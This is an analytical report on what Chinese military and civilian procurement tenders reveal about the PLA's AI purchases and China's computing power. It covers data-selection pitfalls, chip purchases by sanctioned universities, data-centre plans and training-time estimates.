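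The title search and the language model can make the same mistake. Suppose an army unit orders a cluster of ordinary data servers. The word "cluster" gets the notice through the first search, and "data" and "server" in the title mark it as AI-related. The model may reasonably agree, because the servers process data and could support AI. Because the two agree, nobody has to read the notice. The result fits CSET's broad definition, but a reader who sees a total for "AI-related" contracts may not expect it to include ordinary data servers.

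After CSET selected the award notices, GPT-4.1-mini extracted each project's title, value, winner and bidders. It also translated the RFPs into English. The researchers checked a sample of the output by hand. Probasco and colleagues then read a large share of the RFPs and referred to the original Chinese, since a mistranslated phrase could change the apparent purpose of a system. Their descriptions of individual projects are therefore more reliable than a count of everything the software selected. They did not publish counts by technique or military task, because many RFPs were too vague or covered more than one technique or task.

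### Why an accurate classifier can still mislead

When relevant notices are rare, even a low error rate can fill a dataset with irrelevant ones. In an invented example, whose figures do not come from CSET, 3% of 100,000 notices concern AI. A classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly selects 2% of the rest.

| | AI-related | Unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 2,700 | 1,940 | 4,640 |
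| Rejected | 300 | 95,060 | 95,360 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Only 2,700 of the 4,640 selected notices, or 58%, concern AI. If *p* is the share of all notices that are relevant, *r* is the share of relevant notices the classifier selects, and *f* is the share of irrelevant notices it selects, then the proportion of its selections that are relevant is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0194), or about 0.58.

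A keyword search before classification helps by raising the share of relevant notices. If that share rose from 3% to 10%, about 83% of the notices selected by the same classifier would be relevant. However, the search would also discard any relevant notice that contains none of the keywords.

Reading all 4,640 selected notices would remove the false hits but would not recover the 300 AI notices that the classifier missed. Researchers would have to read a sample of the rejected notices to estimate how many the classifier missed. Only about three in every thousand rejected notices concern AI, so a sample of a few hundred might contain none.

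Errors of this kind also distort trends. Suppose 4% of the 100,000 notices concern AI the following year, an increase of a third. The classifier would select 5,520 notices, only 19% more than before, because the number of false hits would hardly change. Conversely, a change in how buyers write titles could produce apparent growth without any new AI projects.

### Two chips for a management school

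A purchase may leave little of this paper trail visible. NPU bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan, below the 1 million yuan at which the university's rules require a statement of intent and normally an open tender. An analyst who watched only the national portal would probably have missed the purchase.

The rules provide two usual routes for a purchase of this size. For ordinary goods, the university publicly invites suppliers to compete in a procedure called *bixuan* (比选) and posts the result on its central procurement page. For research equipment, it uses *jingxuan* (竞选), in which the school that wants the goods can choose the competing suppliers, normally at least three. The school posts the result on its own website, where the rules require it to stay up for only one day.

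The management school has posted results on its own site before. NPU School of Management's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Experimental Computer Procurement Project* (2025) gives the supplier's name and address, the total price, and the brand, model, quantity and unit price of 60 HP desktop computers. NPU School of Management's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Procurement Project* (2025) covers a purchase of 638,000 yuan, in the same price band as the H200s. If the school bought the chips by *jingxuan*, the results announcement may have been the only public notice of the purchase.

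That notice names the winning supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, but does not confirm that the chips arrived, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out. AsiaOne carries the Reuters investigation under the headline *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), which goes slightly further than the notice if "bought" means that the university has the chips. Neither the university nor Nvidia replied to Reuters, which could not find contact details for the supplier.

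The notice is more significant because the university has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 BIS has had a policy of refusing most licences for it. The looser H200 rules of January 2026 did not change this, so the university is very unlikely to have got the chips through a licensed sale. It is not known who brought them into China or whether that person knew where they would end up.

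A contract and an acceptance record could answer some of these questions. NPU's contract rules (2025) cover every contract from signing to archiving, so the university should have a record of what happened after the award, but for the chips only the award is public. The purchasing rules also allow a school to withhold a *jingxuan* result if it involves sensitive imported research equipment, so the absence of similar notices is poor evidence that NPU bought no other chips.

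The university's rentals are slightly better documented. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* describes records in which the university's cybersecurity school sought to rent access to H200s. AsiaOne reports that in January 2026 the school awarded two seven-month contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, each for access to servers with eight H200s. The request and the awards probably belong to the same project, but an analyst would need to match the project names or numbers to be certain. Even an acceptance record for a rental would show only that the service worked, not where the servers were.

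## What have tenders shown about the Chinese military's use of AI?

Tenders show that the PLA has sought AI for many different jobs since at least 2020 and mostly buys it in small amounts. Most of the numbers come from three CSET studies. Since 2025, journalists and think tanks have also reported on tenders that mention particular language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### A first count, from 2020

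Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement records that the PLA and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were labelled "confidential" or "secret", so the researchers concentrated on the public ones. Of these, 18,354 announced contracts for equipment, ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract titles for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" (智能) and "unmanned" (无人), and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched the term "learning" (学习), leaving 343.

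The study's best-known figure, that AI made up 1.9% of public contracts, comes from 343 AI contracts out of 18,354 equipment contracts. It is not a share of all 66,207 records or of the money spent. The contracts also came from a wider range of buyers than the study's term "PLA contracts" suggests. The army, navy, air force and two other service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354, and state-owned defence companies, military research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. According to the study's list of buyers, the five branches awarded 188 of the AI contracts, which is about 5% of their contracts, compared with about 1% for the other buyers.

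CSET used the 1.9% to estimate how much the PLA spends on AI. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment made up 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year for which China published details. At that share, equipment spending would be about $86 billion, and 1.9% of that is $1.6 billion a year. Fedasiuk and colleagues called this a minimum, because it leaves out research spending and the most expensive projects are probably secret.

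The calculation assumes that AI's share of the money matches its share of the contracts. That is doubtful, since the equipment budget also covers warships and fighter aircraft, while the average AI contract with a published price was worth $240,000. At that average, all 343 contracts would have cost about $82 million. If AI contracts are smaller than other equipment contracts, 1.9% is too high and $1.6 billion may not be a minimum. But using the service branches' 5% would give more than $4 billion. The estimate is a rough guess rather than a measurement of spending.

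The researchers also sorted the 343 contracts by use:

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | A $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Software to process text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Equipment that predicts faults |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A system for sorting public opinion online |
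| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulator for drone pilots |
| Command and control | 15 | Software to help battalion and company commanders decide |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | Detection of targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

Most of the vehicles were aircraft, and the researchers often could not tell whether an aircraft flew itself or had a remote pilot. The small number for command and control is surprising, because Chinese military writers expect AI to transform it. Fedasiuk and colleagues suspected that the most important projects were secret, so they also used advertisements from companies that claimed the PLA as a customer or partner. They could not confirm from procurement records that the PLA had bought the products.

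### Who wins the contracts

Of the 273 suppliers in the 2020 contracts, 166 were private companies. Most suppliers won only one contract and none won more than four, so the contracts are weak evidence of which suppliers mattered most to the PLA.

McFaul and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, which name 1,560 winners. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were nontraditional vendors, CSET's term for companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned or as part of a research institution. Another 55 were universities and other research institutions, and the remaining 40 were state-owned enterprises.

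The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but they earned much less than the state-owned enterprises. Among contracts with a published price, the state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million, an average of $747,340 per contract, and the nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million, an average of $170,048.

Older defence suppliers also dominate the top of the list. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which bought the two H200 chips, also won 33 contracts as a seller. The most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

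The figure of 764 leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract each. Together they won about 43% of all the contracts, and CSET did not sort them into groups. If most of them are small private companies, as seems likely, nontraditional vendors won many more contracts than the study reports.

Whether a company counts as a nontraditional vendor depends on what it discloses about its ownership. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, counts as one although two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it and its founder used to work at a state-owned aircraft design institute. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Their results are therefore better evidence that the PLA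 buys from newer companies than that it buys from independent ones. Tengden's work for the PLA's Rocket Force is still a real change, because it supplied a complete combat drone, which the PLA had traditionally bought only from state-owned enterprises.

The award notices also show military work at universities that outsiders had not linked closely to the armed forces. ASPI's public tracker rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 29 were rated "high" or "very high" risk, 14 were rated lower and eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. This may be the study's most useful finding for foreign universities choosing research partners.

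McFaul and colleagues also examine whether state-owned enterprises face real competition. Among the bids listed in the notices, state-owned enterprises succeeded 63% of the time and nontraditional vendors 61%. These similar rates suggest that private companies can compete, at least for public contracts of this size. However, each notice lists at most the three best bids, so the rates exclude lower-ranked bids.

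The number of AI awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Earlier months are not comparable because CSET is missing notices from early 2023. CSET calls the rise 16%, although its counts give 20%. The total value of the awards rose by 12.5%. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and CSET does not report whether the PLA's other public purchases grew at the same rate.

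### What the PLA asks for

An award notice may reveal little about a product beyond its title, such as "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". RFPs usually give more detail. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 RFPs, also from 2023 and 2024, to learn what the PLA wanted for command, intelligence, surveillance, communications and cyber operations.

Many requests are for systems that would help the military make decisions. Some would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension at home and abroad. Others would coordinate forces, including one that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armed forces want such tools, but Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA has an extra reason to want them, because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement.

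The PLA asked for software to recognise ships and submarines from sonar and satellite data, and for models of ocean temperature and background noise that would make unusual sounds easier to notice. It also wanted to work out what foreign satellites can do and where they are going. CSET sees a pattern of requests focused on areas of American strength, in this case submarines and satellites.

The requests for propaganda and surveillance tools are unusually explicit. One RFP describes a searchable library of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Several systems would search phones or social media accounts for signs of gambling or attempts to reach foreign websites, but the researchers could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. Many of the other requests are for routine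 work, such as translating Ukrainian documents, maintaining computer networks and forecasting fog.

Probasco and colleagues had to interpret many of these texts. The word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object that a camera or sensor is meant to detect, so an RFP for "target detection" need not involve a weapon. Some requests for satellite-tracking "algorithms" may call for ordinary orbital calculations rather than AI. Requests for network maintenance seldom mentioned AI. The researchers generally included unclear space and cyber requests, and they assumed ocean research had a military or security purpose because the PLA was paying for it. These choices are reasonable in a survey of what the PLA might want, but they make the PLA look more interested in AI than a stricter reading would.

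The wide variety of projects is consistent with CSET's view that the small budgets and short deadlines point to prototypes and trials. But a small RFP could also be for one component of a larger secret system, and its text might not reveal this.

Many RFPs also require a bidder to have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues point out that this excludes new companies, even though the PLA wants to find new suppliers. The requirement is less of a barrier to new technology, because an established contractor can install a model that a younger company developed.

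The study acknowledges its main limit, which is that the RFPs "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". It also had no information on how well any resulting system performed.

### DeepSeek and Qwen

CSET's two large collections end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's models became famous. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an article that BusinessWorld reprinted in October 2025. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models.

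Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same week, gives a higher count, citing dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Reuters saw the report early but could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown found that private companies won most of the contracts. But its leading example, Shanxi 100 Trust, had defence contracts for AI hardware, which reveal less about how the PLA uses DeepSeek than software contracts would.

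Jamestown also read articles by Chinese military researchers, which suggest that the PLA has not settled the matter. Many authors praised DeepSeek because it needs relatively little computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Researchers at an army academy warned that one version sometimes proposed dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others noted that the tests had been too small to prove much.

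*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gives examples from newer requests for proposals. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, summarise and write documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests involved controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and producing propaganda. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. A research laboratory planned to use DeepSeek and Qwen to model electromagnetic and infrared signals.

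Most of the work in the August request is ordinary office work. The other requests are closer to combat, but McFaul and Bresnick go beyond their evidence when they write that the PLA "is deploying those models". They cite requests for proposals, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the article that such requests do not permit comprehensive claims about adoption.

A tender that mentions DeepSeek does not show that the company works for the PLA, because the weights of its models are public and a contractor can install them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, but confirming that would require evidence other than these tenders.

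The newest evidence comes from a report by two US House committees. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, the committees cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The PLA had also explored using these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from the Chinese company MiniMax to write software on isolated networks. This suggests that its interest now extends well beyond DeepSeek. The story also mentions a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Both phrases appear in the Anhui notice that McFaul and Bresnick described seven months earlier, so the committees may have been citing the same document.

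Searching tenders for the names of Chinese models will miss some military uses of AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in defence work. McFaul and Bresnick announced fuller CSET studies of the PLA's requests for language models and for computing power, but neither was among the reports CSET listed for September 2026.

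### What the studies agree on, and why they do not show a trend

CSET's studies describe similar AI purchases by the PLA in 2020 and in 2023–24. The average AI contract with a published price was worth about $240,000 in the first period and $256,000 in the second. About two-thirds of the private suppliers in each period were founded after about 2010, and most suppliers were not on American restriction lists. The PLA was also clearly interested in finding submarines in both periods. All three studies depend on what the PLA chose to publish, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

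The samples behind these totals are too different to show that military AI is growing very fast. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, uses just two keywords to identify AI tenders.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Public equipment contracts from the PLA and state-owned defence companies, selected with 14 keywords and by hand | April to November 2020 | 343 |
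| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices, mostly from the PLA, under a broad definition of AI | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 |
| Probasco and colleagues | PLA requests, under the same definition | 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 |
| Datenna | PLA tenders with the words "smart" (智能) or "intelligence" (智慧) | From a database that begins in 2020 | 1,617 |
| Jamestown Foundation | PLA procurement documents that mention DeepSeek | Six months of 2025 | Dozens |

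Between 2020 and 2023–24, CSET's count of AI awards rose from about 43 a month to 119. Some of that increase may be real, but CSET had also replaced its 14 keywords with several hundred and added a language model to help with sorting. The mix of buyers may also differ between the two samples. In 2020, the five service branches placed just over half of the 343 AI contracts, and one state-owned company, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, placed 82 together with its subsidiaries. In the later sample, the PLA was the buyer in most cases, and state-owned defence companies were buyers less often.

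The ratio of the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests is not a success rate, even though both cover the same two years, because one purchase can produce more than one document that CSET counts as an RFP. Some awards also have no earlier public request, and others may never be made public.

The total number of military tenders is uncertain. Jamestown puts it at about 25,000 a day on the PLA's procurement platform. At that rate, the 850,000 records Datenna has collected since 2020 would amount to only 34 days of notices. The two organisations must be counting different things or covering very different parts of the system, so percentages based on their totals cannot be compared. Datenna's 1,617 tenders are about 0.2% of its database, a tenth of CSET's 1.9%, but this does not mean that the PLA's interest in AI has fallen.

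Which subjects appear most often also depends on how researchers divided up the work. Vehicles were the largest group in 2020, while decision-support systems are much more prominent in the study of RFPs, for which Probasco and colleagues had set aside most requests for drones and robots for a later paper. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, The Decoder's report on a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers, says the PLA was still requesting drones and robots.

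Measuring a trend would require applying one definition of AI to the same kinds of notice from the same buyers every year. CSET has published part of the data needed, its raw award data from 2020, on GitHub. Anyone with a collection of later notices could select the purchases by the five service branches, search their titles for the original 14 keywords, and see whether the share was still about 5%.

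## What do tenders reveal about China's computing power?

Tenders for computing hardware are easier to interpret than tenders for military software, because buyers usually state how many servers they want and which components the servers must contain. Analysts can use these details to estimate what a site could train. But many of the largest projects in Chinese records are still plans, and most of the better-documented purchases are small.

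### Large projects

In November 2026, Reuters counted 23 billion yuan of Nvidia-based projects. According to Financial Express, that figure covers planned investments and signed contracts as well as finished installations. Baptista describes individual projects, five of which total 14.1 billion yuan.

| Province | Value (yuan) | Planned chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian | 6.2 billion | H100 | Proposal seeking commercial partners |
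| Shaanxi | 3 billion | H100 and H200 | A state-owned group's subsidiary has won a contract for part of the project |
| Jilin | 2.26 billion | H100 and Chinese chips | Government prospectus; the developer expects bank loans to cover about 80% |
| Inner Mongolia | 1.5 billion | 625 H200 servers | Work has reportedly begun on two buildings |
| Gansu | 1.16 billion | About 3,072 H100s and H200s | Construction contract awarded; delivery of the chips unconfirmed |

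If Reuters counted these projects at their full value, the proposals in Fujian and Jilin make up more than a third of the 23 billion yuan. The large sites that Baptista describes as already running use the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The evidence for large working clusters of H100s or H200s is therefore much weaker than the total suggests.

Some of the budgets also look low. Inner Mongolia's 625 servers would hold 5,000 chips at the usual eight per server, so the budget works out to 300,000 yuan per chip, including the buildings. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about 437,000 yuan for each of its two H200s. A large buyer might get a better price, or the developer might plan to lease the servers, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the project will go ahead as described.

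An earlier Reuters review, from December 2025, found similar plans. MForum.ru's *Китайские компании уже применяют Nvidia H200?* (2025), a Russian summary, includes a tender from Binhai county in Jiangsu for 48 servers with 384 H200s, and a filing in Hubei for 128 H200 servers for the state-owned carrier China Unicom. The Hubei project would cost 307 million yuan, again about 300,000 yuan per chip, so developers may have used a similar bulk price. In Burqin, in northern Xinjiang, a project worth 1.86 billion yuan would have 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and only 100 with H100s or H200s, so it would be misleading to count its full value as an Nvidia project.

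Bloomberg's 2025 investigation of Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai covered plans for far more chips. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments there approved 39 data centres whose developers wanted about 115,000 H100s and H200s. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 70% of the computing power would go to one state-owned site in Yiwu County. The energy company Nyocor planned another site with 625 H100 servers, beginning with 250. Inner Mongolia's plan has the same number of servers, perhaps because 625 servers with eight chips each hold a round 5,000 chips.

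*China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reports that at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing by June 2025. People familiar with American investigations and the Chinese black market told Bloomberg that they doubted anyone could smuggle over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and US officials thought only about 25,000 had reached China. But the Center for a New American Security has estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 American chips in 2024 alone, according to The Wire China. The 115,000 chips in the Xinjiang plans are nearly five times as many restricted chips as China had by the officials' estimate, but fewer than were smuggled in during 2024 by the Center's. The project approvals cannot show which estimate is closer.

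Investigations that search for Nvidia's products will miss projects that use Chinese ones. In November 2026 the state-owned carrier China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, to form "supernodes" in which chips in many servers work together as one large unit. At eight chips per server the order would be about 42,000 chips, but supernode servers may hold a different number. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that such tenders let foreigners see what China is really buying and make talk of smuggled chips absurd. The article is right that analysts should look at ordinary purchases too, but it names neither the chips nor the winning suppliers, so the tender is weak evidence for its claim about Chinese chips.

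According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said on 4 December that the company had six clusters of Chinese AI hardware, each with around 10,000 chips, and had trained its Xing-4.1 model on Huawei's Ascend 910C. This is more direct evidence than a tender because it describes installed equipment, though it is the company's account of its own success.

Another China Telecom purchase shows how easy it is to count the wrong servers. In mid-2026 the company chose suppliers for 40,000 Chinese "high-performance" servers for nearly 11.5 billion yuan. UDN's *華為鯤鵬奪伺服器大單* reports that about 70% of the order by value went to makers of servers that use Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Kunpeng chips are for general computing, unlike Huawei's Ascend AI chips. An analyst who treated all 40,000 as AI servers would get a figure more than seven times the size of the November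 order.

Some buyers now invite bids for the capacity to generate tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, instead of for servers. China Telecom's Ningxia branch has invited bids for a "token factory" with an estimated value of 17.4 billion yuan, according to UDN's *寧夏電信發布「Token工廠」68億採購專案 網路大廠加速卡位*. The branch originally required delivery within ten days and later extended this to 30, so bidders probably needed to have the hardware already. Adding the contract to a total for new data centres could therefore count the same chips twice.

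### From servers to training time

The number of chips means more when it is converted into the time needed to train a model. Developers measure training in operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The time required is:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

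Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose some speed while waiting for data or for each other. The calculation for Inner Mongolia assumes 40% utilisation and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is about right for an H200 working with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The planned 5,000 chips would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

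This result applies only if the developer builds the site as planned and uses every chip for the same training run. The run would take 77 days at 30% utilisation and 46 days at 50%. Uncertainty about delivery affects the estimate much more, since the run would take about 289 days if only 1,000 of the chips arrived.

The same assumptions give very different times for other sites. The H100 and H200 have about the same peak speed, although the H200 has more memory.

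| Site | Nvidia chips | Evidence | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu County, Xinjiang | About 80,500 | Investment plans | 4 days |
| Urumqi, Xinjiang | Over 8,000 | Tender describing a planned centre | Under 36 days |
| Inner Mongolia | 5,000 | Proposal; some construction | 58 days |
| Gansu | About 3,072 | Construction contract | 94 days |
| Xiaogan, Hubei | 1,024 | Regulatory filing | 283 days |
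| Binhai, Jiangsu | 384 | Tender | 2.1 years |
| One eight-chip server | 8 | Typical university request | 99 years |

The figure for Yiwu is especially optimistic, because keeping 80,500 chips busy on one job is harder than keeping a few thousand busy. The calculation for Urumqi leaves out the tender's 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Many Chinese documents give a site's total speed in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations a second) instead of a number of chips. Treating each petaflop as one H200 is unreliable, because chips can work faster with less precise numbers and advertised speeds do not always refer to the same kind of calculation. Tom's Hardware repeats a comparison that equates 24,000 petaflops in Xinjiang with about 12,000 H100s, or two petaflops per chip. In contrast, loan records described in The Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million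 in AI servers in China* (2026) list 1,024 unnamed chips at "989 PFLOPs", or slightly less than one petaflop per chip. An analyst who mixed the two conventions could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two.

A tender is more useful when the buyer specifies the numerical precision of the computing power. Guangxi's information centre did so in a 2026 draft tender for computing services for the regional government's cloud. One part requires at least 354 petaflops at 16-bit precision for no more than 41.94 million yuan, and another requires 35 petaflops for no more than 15.22 million. The smaller part allows almost four times as much money per petaflop, though both parts also include storage and the services may differ. Estimating a site's computing speed from its budget would be very unreliable.

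### Small purchases by the military and universities

Before the export controls existed, CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The orders were small, at about four chips per contract. Xilinx and Microsemi were also better known for reprogrammable chips than for the processors that train large models.

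Chinese chips have since become more common in military records. The Jamestown Foundation found contracts for which Huawei's AI chips were an important selling point, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA documents require domestic technology, but they also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, including a research laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen H100s.

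*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, summarises the largest published study of the military's demand for chips. The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

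These counts include records from when the chips could be sold legally, so they don't measure illegal sales. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until 2022, and WireScreen's records begin in 2019. All 70 records for the A800 date from the year or so when its sale was legal. The word "acquiring" in the title also overstates the evidence, since The Wire China reports that the records do not show whether controlled items reached the military. The study is better evidence that PLA units kept asking for these chips after each new restriction. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, which suggest that the restrictions made the chips harder to get.

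A contract's value can be a poor guide to the number of chips it covers. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan that included just four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China. In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers, for 396 million yuan. That is about 835,000 yuan per node, less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid for two H200s. WireScreen's announcement gives neither the chip model nor the number of chips in each node, so assuming eight per node would be a guess.

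In June 2026 Bloomberg identified seven universities that work with the military and were also seeking to buy or rent H200s, often in quantities as small as one eight-chip server. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, are on the Entity List. Records going back to 2011 show that more than 25 universities and laboratories with military or defence ties had used or sought older Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations and could not tell whether any of the seven had gained access to H200s.

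By November, Reuters had found more definite evidence. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 showing that universities and research institutions bought restricted Nvidia chips or rented computing services that used them. Northwestern Polytechnical University had five rental contracts. Baptista also reports that Shenzhen University awarded a contract for three H100s in September.

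Some institutions have bought Nvidia chips more than once. The Straits Times' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) reports that Harbin Institute of Technology, another university on the Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. It bought a server with eight more in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers with sanctioned Nvidia*. The purchases suggest lasting demand, but 14 chips would not make a large cluster.

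C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The sellers were often regional companies with no established authorisation to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS argues that the true number is almost certainly higher, because its count covered only about six months and included only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

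C4ADS counts 56 chips, but its examples are not all confirmed chip purchases. A state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s, but Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Peking University's health science centre bought networking equipment and a Huawei server, while the entry for Minzu University of China mentions only a "facial recognition server". The fact sheet does not list all 56 chips, so readers cannot tell whether they include the twelve in the Shanghai tender. C4ADS offers the underlying documents on request.

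### Identifying a chip from its specifications

In April 2026 Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation published a study of chip tenders from late 2025. According to Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*, they examined documents from at least seven Chinese institutions on the commercial platform Zhiliao. Several didn't name the product but described "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory that could move data in and out at 4.8 terabytes a second. The researchers concluded that the buyers wanted Nvidia's H200.

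Live in the Future and Tom's Hardware give figures that allow a comparison with other chips.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 64 GB | About 1.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 144 GB | Not stated |

Only the H200 matches both numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 would satisfy a minimum of 141 GB, but the company did not expect to release it until late 2026. Live in the Future leaves out the Ascend 910C, which was already in use. It reportedly has 128 GB, which is closer to 141 GB but still below it.

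A more serious omission is a later version of the H20, which appears to have 141 GB of the same type of memory as the H200. If so, a requirement for 141 GB does not prove that a buyer wanted an H200, and bandwidth may not distinguish the two chips either. This matters because Washington had begun to approve H20 sales in August 2025, a few months before these tenders. Processing speed would be a much better test, since a Council on Foreign Relations estimate cited by Bloomberg puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

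The same test would help with two other documents, from Henan University of Economics and Law and China National Nuclear Corporation. Both named the H20 but required more than it could deliver, which Live in the Future treats as a disguise for the H200. If the requirements exceeded the ordinary H20 only in memory, the buyers may have wanted the later version of the H20. If the requirements also included the H200's processing speed, Live in the Future's explanation is much more likely.

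Other evidence supports the conclusion that universities wanted H200s. Jilin University and Zhejiang University of Technology, both among the institutions studied, named the chip in documents from November and December 2025. Similar specifications elsewhere could therefore plausibly refer to the H200, but the documents also suggest that some buyers saw no need to hide their choice.

The word "domestic" may have an innocent explanation too. It may refer to the server rather than its chips, so an analyst should not assume that the buyer was lying. On Xi'an Jiaotong University's form for an AI cluster, staff must tick a box to allow imported products, and if they leave it empty, bidders may offer only domestic ones. A server assembled in China could count as domestic even with foreign chips inside. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips in servers from the approved Chinese brands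 Sugon and Inspur.

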